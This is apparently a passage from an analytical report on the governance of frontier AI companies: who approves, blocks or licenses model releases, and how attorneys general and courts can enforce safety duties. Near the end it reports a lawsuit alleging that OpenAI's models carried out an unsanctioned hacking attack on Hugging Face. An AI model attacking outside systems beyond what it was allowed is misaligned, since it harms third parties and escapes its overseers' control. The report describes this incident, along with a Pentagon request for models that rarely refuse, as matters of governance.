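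Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site, cites an investigation by The New Yorker in reporting that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. It also reports that OpenAI's leadership was unaware of the test at the time, which is consistent with OpenAI advising against it only if the advice came from lower-ranking staff. Tasha McCauley, then a director of the nonprofit, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in India but later confirmed it.

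Microsoft probably disregarded OpenAI's advice on another occasion too. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a Bing chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4. Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023, and some early users had disturbing conversations like the one on the forum.

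Musk's lawyer contended that Altman released a later OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. TechCrunch describes the India deployment as one of the warning signs that led the nonprofit's board to fire Altman in 2023. In recorded testimony, McCauley said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

The nonprofit had direct authority over OpenAI's management in 2022, but it could not prevent the India test because Microsoft already had the model and the directors did not know what Microsoft was doing with it. The present committee would have the same difficulty, because its approval right covers OpenAI's actions and not a release by Microsoft. Its best chance to intervene would come earlier, when OpenAI hands the weights to Microsoft, because that is an action by OpenAI and clearly affects security.

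If the committee blocked the handover, OpenAI might be in breach of its contract with Microsoft. OpenAI could avoid this problem with a clause that excludes any model the committee has halted. It is not public whether Microsoft's licence contains such a clause, and OpenAI's April announcement mentions neither the committee nor the joint board.

### When a licence counts as a sale

On grounds other than safety, the nonprofit's best chance of blocking a licence directly is the third approval in paragraph 7 of the memorandum, which covers a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a "sale of material assets". The memorandum defines neither term and does not mention licences.

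Similarly, Section 271 of Delaware's corporation law requires a stockholder vote before a corporation sells, leases or exchanges "all or substantially all" of its property and assets. The courts set this threshold high. In *Gimbel v. Signal* (1974), the Delaware Court of Chancery asked whether the assets were vital to the business and whether the sale struck at the corporation's existence and purpose. It concluded that an oil subsidiary with about a quarter of Signal's assets did not qualify. In *Hollinger* (2004), the same court allowed a newspaper group to sell roughly half of its business, the publisher of The Daily Telegraph, without a vote.

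Paragraph 7 is probably easier to satisfy, since an asset can be material without being nearly everything a company owns. However, the word "sale" is narrower than "sell, lease or exchange". A company that grants a non-exclusive licence keeps the model and can license it again, which it could not do after a sale. US copyright law likewise treats an exclusive licence as a transfer of ownership and a non-exclusive one as only permission, although it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all.

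The term "Deemed Liquidation Event" may help the nonprofit more. Many American startups use the definition in the model charter published by the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body. That definition includes an "exclusive license" of all or substantially all of a company's assets. If OpenAI's definition does too, a broad enough exclusive licence needs the nonprofit's consent even if it isn't a sale.

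The table applies these rules to four invented deals. All the answers are inferences, because no court appears to have applied paragraph 7 to a licence and the contract containing the committee's approval right is not public.

| Invented deal | Sale of material assets? | Related to safety and security? | Could only replacing directors stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone company resells OpenAI's models through an interface | No | Only if it changes the safeguards or the risk | Usually |
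| One buyer gets an exclusive licence to all future models | Probably | Probably | No |
| A cloud provider gets a copy of one model's weights | Probably not | Yes | No |
| An army uses a model on a classified network | No | Probably, though the company could dispute it | Only if the company won that dispute |

**Resale through an interface.** A Brazilian phone company agrees to pay OpenAI $2 billion a year to offer its models to subscribers under the phone company's own brand. Every request still goes to OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI hands over no asset and paragraph 7 does not apply, however large the payments. If the phone company wanted to remove age checks for teenagers, the committee could object on safety grounds. If the nonprofit only thought the price too low or distrusted the phone company's owners, it would have to persuade OpenAI's directors to refuse the deal, or replace them before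 they signed it.

**An exclusive licence to all future models.** Suppose an investment group offers $400 billion for the exclusive right to use and sell every model OpenAI builds until 2040, leaving OpenAI only the right to do research. OpenAI could not grant full exclusivity immediately, because Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 unless Microsoft agrees to give it up. The deal would still transfer most of OpenAI's future commercial business to the group.

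The company's lawyers could argue that it would still own the models, that it can't sell models it hasn't built, and that the drafters of paragraph 7 could have written "licence" if they had meant it. The nonprofit would reply that an AI company with no right to sell its models has in effect sold its business. It could also cite the *Gimbel* test, since the deal would change the company's purpose. A court would probably agree with the nonprofit. The court would find it much harder to decide on an exclusive licence for, say, one model in Japan for three years, which might bring in a few percent of revenue.

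The exclusive licence would also give the committee a reason to intervene, because the company would be promising untested models. The committee could refuse its approval unless the contract let OpenAI withhold a model it judged unsafe. Without such a term, every later halt might expose the company to a damages claim, which the directors would be under pressure to avoid.

**Weights for a cloud provider.** A German cloud company wants a copy of OpenAI's newest model so that banks can use it without sending data to the United States. The licence is non-exclusive and OpenAI keeps its own copy, so this is probably not a sale. But the committee has a stronger case for intervening here than in any of the other deals, because the weights could also be stolen from the provider, and the provider's engineers could remove the safeguards. The committee's oversight covers "deployment" and its approval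 right covers the company's actions on security, so it would not need to prove that giving weights to one customer is a "release". It could demand encryption and outside inspections, or refuse the transfer.

OpenAI can now use any cloud provider, but it won't necessarily give every provider weights on such terms. It could rent the machines and keep control of the software and the encryption keys. The committee would then have less to worry about, though it would still need to check each provider's arrangement.

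**Classified military use.** Suppose a European army wants to use a model on a network cut off from the internet and have it refuse fewer requests. This would be a service contract, which can't reasonably be read as a sale of material assets. The committee has a stronger claim, because refusals are among the model's main safeguards. The company might answer that an elected government should decide which lawful military uses are acceptable, and that "safety and security" means the technical safety of models. But even under that narrow definition, the committee could ask whether the altered model might leak or make dangerous mistakes, and whether OpenAI could still detect either. Those questions would be harder to answer because committee members without security clearance could not see how the army used the model.

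### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

OpenAI made an agreement of this kind in February 2026. The previous summer, it had signed a contract worth up to $200 million over two years to build prototypes for the US military. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. An amendment dated 27 February extended OpenAI's work to classified networks, after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. The amendment also allows OpenAI's engineers to work inside military units, including combatant commands, which run operations.

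The papers included an earlier version of the contract that called for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny having agreed to this wording, and that OpenAI says it rejected the phrase in a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said it was not the final version. The February amendment has a section under the same heading on testing and refining Mission Models, but the government redacted all of its text.

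The denials may well be true, since both parties to the contract agree and an agency could easily release the wrong version among hundreds of pages. But neither party has published the final text, so the public can't check what replaced the phrase. Even if the phrase was only a rejected proposal, it shows that the Pentagon wanted OpenAI to loosen a safeguard, and the committee had good reason to examine that request.

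OpenAI says that under the agreement it will run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safeguards, and have "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". Its spokesman says the signed contract forbids using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept argues that the wording still permits any use the government considers legal. Even if that is true, OpenAI could not easily defend the contract on safety grounds and also claim that it has nothing to do with safety and security, so the committee's approval right probably covered it.

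There is no public evidence that the committee reviewed the contract, and OpenAI does not appear to have answered Not For Private Gain's question about it. The amendment's "System Oversight" section might describe a role for the committee, but the government redacted that too. OpenAI's account doesn't mention the committee or the nonprofit.

Everyone named in public accounts of the deal works for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman announced it in a post, and that two of OpenAI's national security officials, Sasha Baker and Katrina Mulligan, spoke to staff about the Pentagon at a company meeting. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed", so part-time committee members may have had little time to read the final terms. But they could have seen earlier versions, because OpenAI signed a document about the expanded contract on 6 February, three weeks before the classified agreement.

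The committee still had time to ask for changes after 27 February. Critics complained that the terms left room for domestic surveillance, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that Altman had approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract. The two sides agreed to add protections within days of announcing the deal.

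## Who decides at companies without a nonprofit parent

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, yet it refused the Pentagon's terms before OpenAI signed its classified agreement. Google, Meta and xAI have no nonprofit parent either. At all four, managers approve releases and the board can overrule them, so the companies differ mainly in who can replace the board. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Google's AI laboratory is a division of Alphabet, a listed company whose two founders together hold a little over half of the votes. At Meta and xAI, the person who runs the company also controls the votes.

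### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its purpose under its certificate of incorporation is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). In 2023 the company set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and gave it a special class of shares, Class T stock. The shares pay nothing, but they let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. Under the original plan, the number of these directors would grow from one to three as time passed and Anthropic raised more money.

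In April 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust were now a majority. They remained a majority after the company's stock market listing on 19 November. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the trust holds a single Class T share that elects four of the seven directors.

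The trust has no direct say over a particular release. Anthropic's S-1, the public document a company files before it lists its shares, states that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They also can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). They choose directors and advise the board and the company's leaders on Anthropic's public benefit mission. The 2023 terms also entitled the trust to notice of some actions that could greatly alter the business, but that right doesn't let it block them. Anthropic's trust appears to have no equivalent of the six approval rights held by OpenAI's nonprofit, or of the nonprofit's committee that can halt a release.

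Suppose the trustees learn in March that Anthropic plans to launch a model in May, and they consider the model too dangerous. They can ask the four Class T directors to vote against the launch. If all four agree, they outvote the other three. If one refuses, the board approves the launch four to three, but the trust can remove that director and elect someone else before the board votes again. The trust could therefore probably stop a launch it knew about two months ahead, but it would have little chance if it heard about the plan the night before.

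Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs Anthropic's trust. Anthropic seeks trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can pick a sensible director without knowing how to read test results, but they would need some technical help to notice if that director was approving dangerous models.

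### How the founders can overrule the trust

From the start, a large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic described this arrangement in 2023 as a failsafe. The required share of stockholders rose as the trust gained power over the board, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages. Under the trust agreement, the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough can also enforce the trust's own rules against it.

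The listing changed which stockholders matter. Anthropic now has five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and most existing owners | One per share |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share |
| T | The trust | Elects a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a narrow set of protections |
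| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |

Class A holders together have 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares Anthropic sells, so the founders can normally fill the three seats that the trust does not fill. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees, voting together, can also overrule the trust. The employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so these voters are probably more sympathetic to the mission than an ordinary investor, but they still work for the founders.

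The trust is therefore better protected against outside investors than against the people who run Anthropic. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, but neither can vote its shares on ordinary matters. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei because he wanted to launch a model they thought unsafe, however, he and his fellow founders could ask employees to join them in changing the trust's powers. The November 2023 fight at OpenAI suggests that most employees might side with the founders, and at Anthropic they could vote as well as threaten to resign.

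Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to cast the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of them can direct it. If there is no majority, the share's votes generally follow the pattern of the Class A votes, so public investors would decide the outcome. The seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

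The founders' control can end. According to International Business Times, if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The trust would keep its majority and no longer have to contend with the founders' votes. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board would also divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, so a hostile buyer of ordinary shares could not replace all the remaining directors at one meeting.

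### The officers who approve a release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains its rules on dangerous models. Under version 2, from October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for deployment. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before going ahead, but neither body had to approve it. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, rewrote much of the policy but appears to leave the decision with the same two officers.

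Jared Kaplan became the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. He and Amodei are both founders, so the two people who approve a release also hold two of the seven votes on the Class F share. Kaplan owns as much of the company as Amodei does, to within about 1%. He depends on Amodei less than a hired officer would, but he has the same financial interest in a launch.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard, its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in the first Trump White House. Both seem to sit in seats that the trust fills. The committee can presumably demand information and take a dispute to the full board, where directors chosen by the trust have a majority. Nothing public indicates that it can halt a release by itself, though OpenAI's committee can.

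Anthropic's directors also work under a weaker rule than OpenAI's. OpenAI's company directors must disregard profit on safety and security questions, while Anthropic's have a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance profit against other interests in every decision. An Anthropic director who allowed a risky launch because the company needed the money would have some legal protection.

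Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board-level AI safety committee. Anthropic already seems to comply, but OpenAI's company might have to create a committee because the existing one belongs to the nonprofit. This requirement would do more good if the law also specified what the committee can stop and what management must tell it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

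In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. It gave access only to selected organisations, under a programme called Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. By June the programme had about 200 members, including the US government.

Anthropic loosened the restriction on 9 June, according to CNA's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*, a Reuters report. It released a public version, Claude Fable 5, which refuses risky cybersecurity requests and passes them to an older model. Organisations that already had the preview could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5. The company planned to add more users gradually through what it called a "trusted-access program".

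Anthropic explained the restriction clearly enough but did not say publicly who decided on it. CNA attributes the decisions to the company, and the only person it quotes is Dianne Penn, a head of product management, who explained what happens when a student asks Fable 5 for help finding vulnerabilities. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Amodei and Kaplan would have approved the arrangement. The trust gained its board majority in the month of the announcement, but nothing published suggests that trustees or directors forced management to hold the model back.

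The US government then also took part in deciding who could use Mythos. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported on 26 June that the government had released the model to some American companies. If a government decides which companies may use a model, Anthropic's officers no longer fully control its deployment, whatever the company's charter says.

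### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon had been an Anthropic customer since 2025, under a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 it demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. On 26 February Amodei published a statement saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's request.

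Anthropic lost a contract. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth also sanctioned the company under two government supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. These laws exist mainly to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of government systems. Anthropic challenged the measures in court in March.

Anthropic declined to grant a licence, in the sense used for OpenAI's contracts. It would let the customer use its models, but not with the rights the customer wanted. Amodei is the only person on record as making the decision. Anthropic does not appear to have published a board vote or said whether it consulted the trust. The trust's directors were not yet a majority of the board in February, so they could not have imposed the refusal on their own, though they may have supported it.

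Almost any chief executive can refuse a contract, even with a powerful customer, without a special body telling them to. The case would have revealed more about Anthropic's structure if investors had tried to reverse the refusal, or if Amodei had wanted to sign and the trust had objected. Neither seems to have happened in public.

### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to win a separate legal status for it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered a structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. According to the newspaper, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review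 the laboratory's work instead.

By then the founders had little to bargain with, because they had already sold the company and it depended on Google for money and computing power. Their main remaining threat was to leave. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their unusual structures into their founding documents or charters while they were still small enough to choose their investors, but OpenAI's investors later obtained large changes.

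In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind, under Hassabis. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets the rules for dangerous models. The February 2025 version assigned review of models that reach a warning level to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and gave as examples two safety councils inside Google DeepMind and a compliance council at Google. When a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, Google can make it generally available only after such a body has found the safety case adequate.

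This rule requires approval, so on paper it is stricter than a power to halt. But the councils are part of the company whose model they review. They answer to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its board, who could presumably change their membership or rules. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, so its directors have no stated public purpose to weigh against profit. They may still refuse a dangerous launch because a disaster would hurt stockholders too, but they have less reason to do so when the risk falls mostly on other people.

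Alphabet's stockholders, other than its founders, have little power over whether a model is released or licensed. Larry Page and Sergey Brin no longer manage the company, but they own most of a class of stock with ten votes per share. If they vote together, they can choose the whole board.

Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026, according to an October report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Google does not appear to have said which person or council decided, or to have cited safety as a reason. The reason may have been commercial, since Google kept improving its cheaper Flash models and announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, so 3.5 Pro would have had few buyers. Without a stated reason, the case is poor evidence that Google's safety councils stop launches. The restricted initial access to Argon is slightly better evidence of caution, though companies also limit access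 when they are short of computing power.

### Meta and Mark Zuckerberg

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairs its board. He holds about 61% of the shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so he can elect every director and replace any who try to dismiss him.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, sorts models by risk. If a model would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, Meta keeps it inside the company until it has reduced the risk. If a model would enable a catastrophe that could not otherwise happen, Meta stops developing it. Senior managers, who all report directly or indirectly to Zuckerberg, decide which category applies after reading assessments by internal and outside researchers.

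Meta has often published its models' weights, and people who have downloaded them can keep using them. Neither Zuckerberg nor a new Meta board could therefore always undo a mistaken release, whereas a new board at OpenAI or Anthropic could do so by withdrawing the model.

In September 2026 Zuckerberg revealed that Meta had delayed the launch of a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat. This is one of the few cases in which a chief executive has personally disclosed a delay and the reason for it. He was arguing, in effect, that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had an interest in showing that companies could restrain themselves. He does not appear to have said who found the problem or whether he overruled anyone. Either way, the final decision was his, since nobody at Meta had the power to launch the model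 over his objection.

It is harder to find out what happens when other people want caution and Zuckerberg does not. In an example from outside AI, The Straits Times reports that Meta for years resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. The shareholders could bring proposals but could not win a vote that Zuckerberg opposed, and the pressure that finally worked came from outside the company.

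### xAI and Elon Musk

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. Fan and Nguyen quote its public goal as "the advancement of collective understanding of the universe." CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up its public benefit status by May 2024 without announcing it. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its own mission.

The change ended the directors' balancing duty, but that duty had been weak, because usually only stockholders can sue to enforce it and Musk was the dominant stockholder. The episode is more useful as a warning that public benefit status may not last. Musk had adopted it voluntarily and dropped it without outside consent. OpenAI's company could not do the same as easily, because it needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission in its certificate.

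SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and listed its own shares in June. According to The Straits Times, the listing concentrates power with Musk, SpaceX's chief executive. SoftwareSeni, a software company's website, puts his share of the votes at 85%. The source is weak, but any share well above half would give him control.

xAI published a risk management framework in August 2025, with tests for dangerous abilities and a plan to make particular employees responsible for particular risks. It did not create a body that could stop a launch against Musk's wishes.

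There is no evidence that xAI held back a finished model for safety reasons in 2026, though it may have delayed some quietly, as OpenAI did before Kolter testified. The closest known case is xAI's decision in January to restrict the image tools of its chatbot, Grok, after users had made sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. By then the tools were already public, and regulators in several countries had begun to act.

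### The powers side by side

The table includes only powers inside each company's structure. "Block" means that people other than the managers who approved a release can stop it.

| Company | Who approves a release | Who can block it | Who can replace the deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or his delegate | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee; the company's board | The company's board for the chief executive; the nonprofit for the directors |
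| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | The board for the officers; the trust for four directors and, in general, the founders for three |
| Google | Managers, after review by internal councils | Alphabet's board | Alphabet's board for the managers; Page and Brin, if they agree, for the directors |
| Meta | Senior managers under Zuckerberg | The board in law, but Zuckerberg can replace it | Zuckerberg |
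| xAI | Musk and his managers | SpaceX's board in law, but Musk can replace it | Musk |

Among these companies, only OpenAI has a body outside the operating company that can stop a particular release. Its advantage over Anthropic is smaller in outside control over choosing directors. OpenAI's nonprofit can appoint all of the company's directors, but most of the nonprofit's own board members also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trust chooses only four of the company's seven directors, but its trustees have no stake in the company and do not run it.

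### Structure and the chief executive's judgement

Events in 2026 give some support to the view that a company's structure matters less than its chief executive's judgement. Anthropic restricted Mythos, Meta delayed Muse and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although the three companies have very different structures. In every case where someone is on record as making or explaining the decision, that person is a manager. Amodei refused the Pentagon and Altman accepted a similar customer, even though only OpenAI has a nonprofit parent.

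These cases are a biased sample, though. Management apparently wanted to be cautious in all of them, so nobody needed to stop it. Governance structure matters most when the chief executive wants to launch a model that somebody else thinks is too dangerous. If Altman wanted to launch such a model, two outside experts and one more committee member could probably halt the release. If Amodei did, four directors could outvote him. If Zuckerberg did, his directors could object, but he decides whether they stay on the board.

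A chief executive's judgement also has to hold up under commercial pressure, and the company's structure affects how much of that pressure he feels. By November Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion was due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Amodei can do so because public shareholders cannot outvote him and the other founders. At an ordinary listed company, a chief executive who delayed the main product for a long time might lose his job.

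The same protection would work just as well for a reckless founder, because whoever holds a block of votes that nobody can overcome decides what the company does. It stops investors from forcing Amodei to be careless, but also from forcing Musk or Zuckerberg to be careful. Anthropic's arrangement is somewhat safer than Musk's or Zuckerberg's, because it requires four founders to agree and gives most board seats to the trust. It would be safer still if the founders and employees could not change the trust's powers.

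Other limits remain even with a good structure and good judgement. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. In the filing, Anthropic treats AI that helps build better AI as the core of its business, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. A trustee who shared that belief might elect the same directors an investor would.

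Over time, a company's governance structure determines whose judgement counts. Anthropic's next chief executive will need the support of a board on which the trust's directors have a majority. At Meta, Zuckerberg's votes will decide who succeeds him, and his successor will be able to rewrite the framework managers use to decide when to hold back a model.

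## Who outside the company can enforce the nonprofit's duties or stop a release

Outsiders can try to affect an OpenAI release in two ways. They can make the nonprofit's directors do their duty, hoping the directors will then use their powers over the company, or they can act against the model itself under a law that applies to any AI developer. Charity law lets only a few people sue over the directors' conduct. Governments rarely stop a model directly, but in June 2026 a US Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released.

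### Who can sue over a charity

American courts leave most lawsuits over a nonprofit's duties to the attorney general, because otherwise everyone the nonprofit is meant to benefit could sue its directors. For OpenAI's nonprofit, that would be about eight billion people. A ChatGPT user who thinks the nonprofit was careless about a new model can write to the attorney general, but she generally can't sue the directors. If the model harms her, she can sue the company as an injured customer, but that case would be about her injury, and the court would not have to decide whether the nonprofit had followed its mission.

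A charity's own directors are the main exception. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), a minority of a college's trustees sued the majority over a plan to turn the college into a conventional medical school. The California Supreme Court let the case proceed, partly because an attorney general may not find out about misconduct that a trustee can see. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so a court might apply Delaware's rules instead. If the court followed *Holt*, Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano could sue the other directors for letting the company ignore a halt. They are the most likely to sue because neither sits on the company's board, but suing would be a drastic step because they would have to keep working with the defendants.

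California's attorney general can also let a private person, called a relator, bring a charity case under his supervision. This helps if his office agrees with a complaint but lacks the staff to pursue it, though not if he has rejected the complaint.

A stock market listing might make it easier to sue OpenAI's directors. Delaware lets stockholders of a public benefit corporation sue over the directors' balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the shares, a stake worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough, and an advocacy group could raise that much. The group might still lose, because directors can easily satisfy the balancing duty. It is also unclear whether the same rule would cover a suit over OpenAI's stricter duty to consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

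### What California's attorney general can do

The California Attorney General's memorandum requires senior members of OpenAI to be available to meet with his office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit board's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available twice a year. OpenAI must help set the agenda and provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". The memorandum does not provide for meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, so the attorney general may hear about safety mainly from the managers that committee oversees.

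The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a weakening of its Class N rights. Changing the mission in the company's certificate of incorporation or moving either organisation's headquarters out of California requires the same notice.

The list doesn't include releasing a model or granting an ordinary licence. OpenAI can launch a model that it rates as Critical, or license one to another cloud provider, without telling the attorney general beforehand. Even a sale of material assets, which needs the nonprofit's written approval, doesn't require notice unless it also involves one of the listed changes. An exclusive licence to all of OpenAI's future models would probably count as such a sale, so it might go through without formal notice to the state.

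The terms for the listed changes are fairly strict. The 21 days start only when the nonprofit has supplied all the material facts, and the nonprofit must pay the reasonable costs of any outside experts the attorney general hires to review the change. He has no veto, but three weeks should be enough time to ask a judge to block the change.

If OpenAI breaks one of its promises, the attorney general can take the dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum sets no penalties, so the judge would have to choose a remedy. For example, a judge who agreed with the stricter reading of the deadline for a second outside director might order OpenAI to remove an existing director from the company's board.

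Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the memorandum, so an advocacy group can't enforce it, and the attorney general might have to enforce the company's promises through the nonprofit. The two organisations were not clearly separate even at the signing, since a deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed for the nonprofit. Neither party can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, so a new nonprofit board could not withdraw on its own.

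Delaware's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. A model launch is not a change in governance, so this commitment probably doesn't cover it either.

### The decision to settle

The two attorneys general could have sued to block the restructuring, but they accepted terms that, as Not For Private Gain objects, left the nonprofit with less control than before. If the nonprofit's directors neglect their duties, the public depends on these two elected officials, who have many other responsibilities, to notice and act. Outsiders can do little to help them because the committee's contract with the company is unpublished.

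Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, defends the settlement by comparing it with OpenAI's first proposal, which would have removed the nonprofit from oversight of the business. Her office hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and negotiated for months after OpenAI dropped that proposal. She wanted to keep the safety mission ahead of profit, keep the nonprofit in control, and ensure it was treated fairly, financially and in access to OpenAI's technology. She says she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, have an "ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable".

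Suing would have been risky for Jennings and Bonta. The nonprofit's directors could have told a judge that they had honestly exchanged some control for a very large stake, and courts are reluctant to second-guess such decisions. But a win would have preserved the old structure, which put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. The attorneys general also had unusual bargaining power, because investors had made billions of dollars conditional on a restructuring and OpenAI had a strong reason to avoid years of litigation. They might have obtained more, such as publication of the committee's contract or a right to veto the listed changes.

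California also had an economic interest in keeping OpenAI. The memorandum credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic impact, and its first numbered term keeps both headquarters in the state. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), an August report found that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI barely a year after settling, though these interests might make a state hesitate to discipline the company.

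### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance (a danger to the community at large) and violated California's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He could bring the same claims against a developer with no nonprofit parent, because neither depends on charity law.

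The state wants a judge to make OpenAI monitor its models properly and test them in secure environments. It is seeking $2,500 for each violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The Associated Press reports that the state also wants any profits from the practices it calls risky. If a judge counted each of the roughly 80 incidents Bonta cites as one violation, the penalties would total about $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They could be far higher if each person OpenAI misled about safety counted as a separate violation. The court order would matter more, because OpenAI could not easily finish a frontier model while a judge was restricting how it tests one.

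OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That is a weak defence against the charge that OpenAI's own tests were unsafe, though it may be a fair complaint about Bonta's choice of defendant.

The case also shows how slowly a state can act. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena, which the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. The complaint followed in mid-November, too late to stop the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing in early September. Bonta could have asked a judge for an emergency order, which can take only days, but he would have needed evidence that the release was likely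 to cause serious harm, and his office was still asking OpenAI for information a month after the launch began.

The Associated Press reports that at least eight other states are suing OpenAI over harm they say its chatbot has done to children and adults. Those cases also concern products already in use.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, acting as a private person, sued in federal court in August 2024 to enforce the nonprofit's mission. He had helped found OpenAI and had given it $38 million through an intermediary before leaving its board in 2018, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury considered three claims: that OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach.

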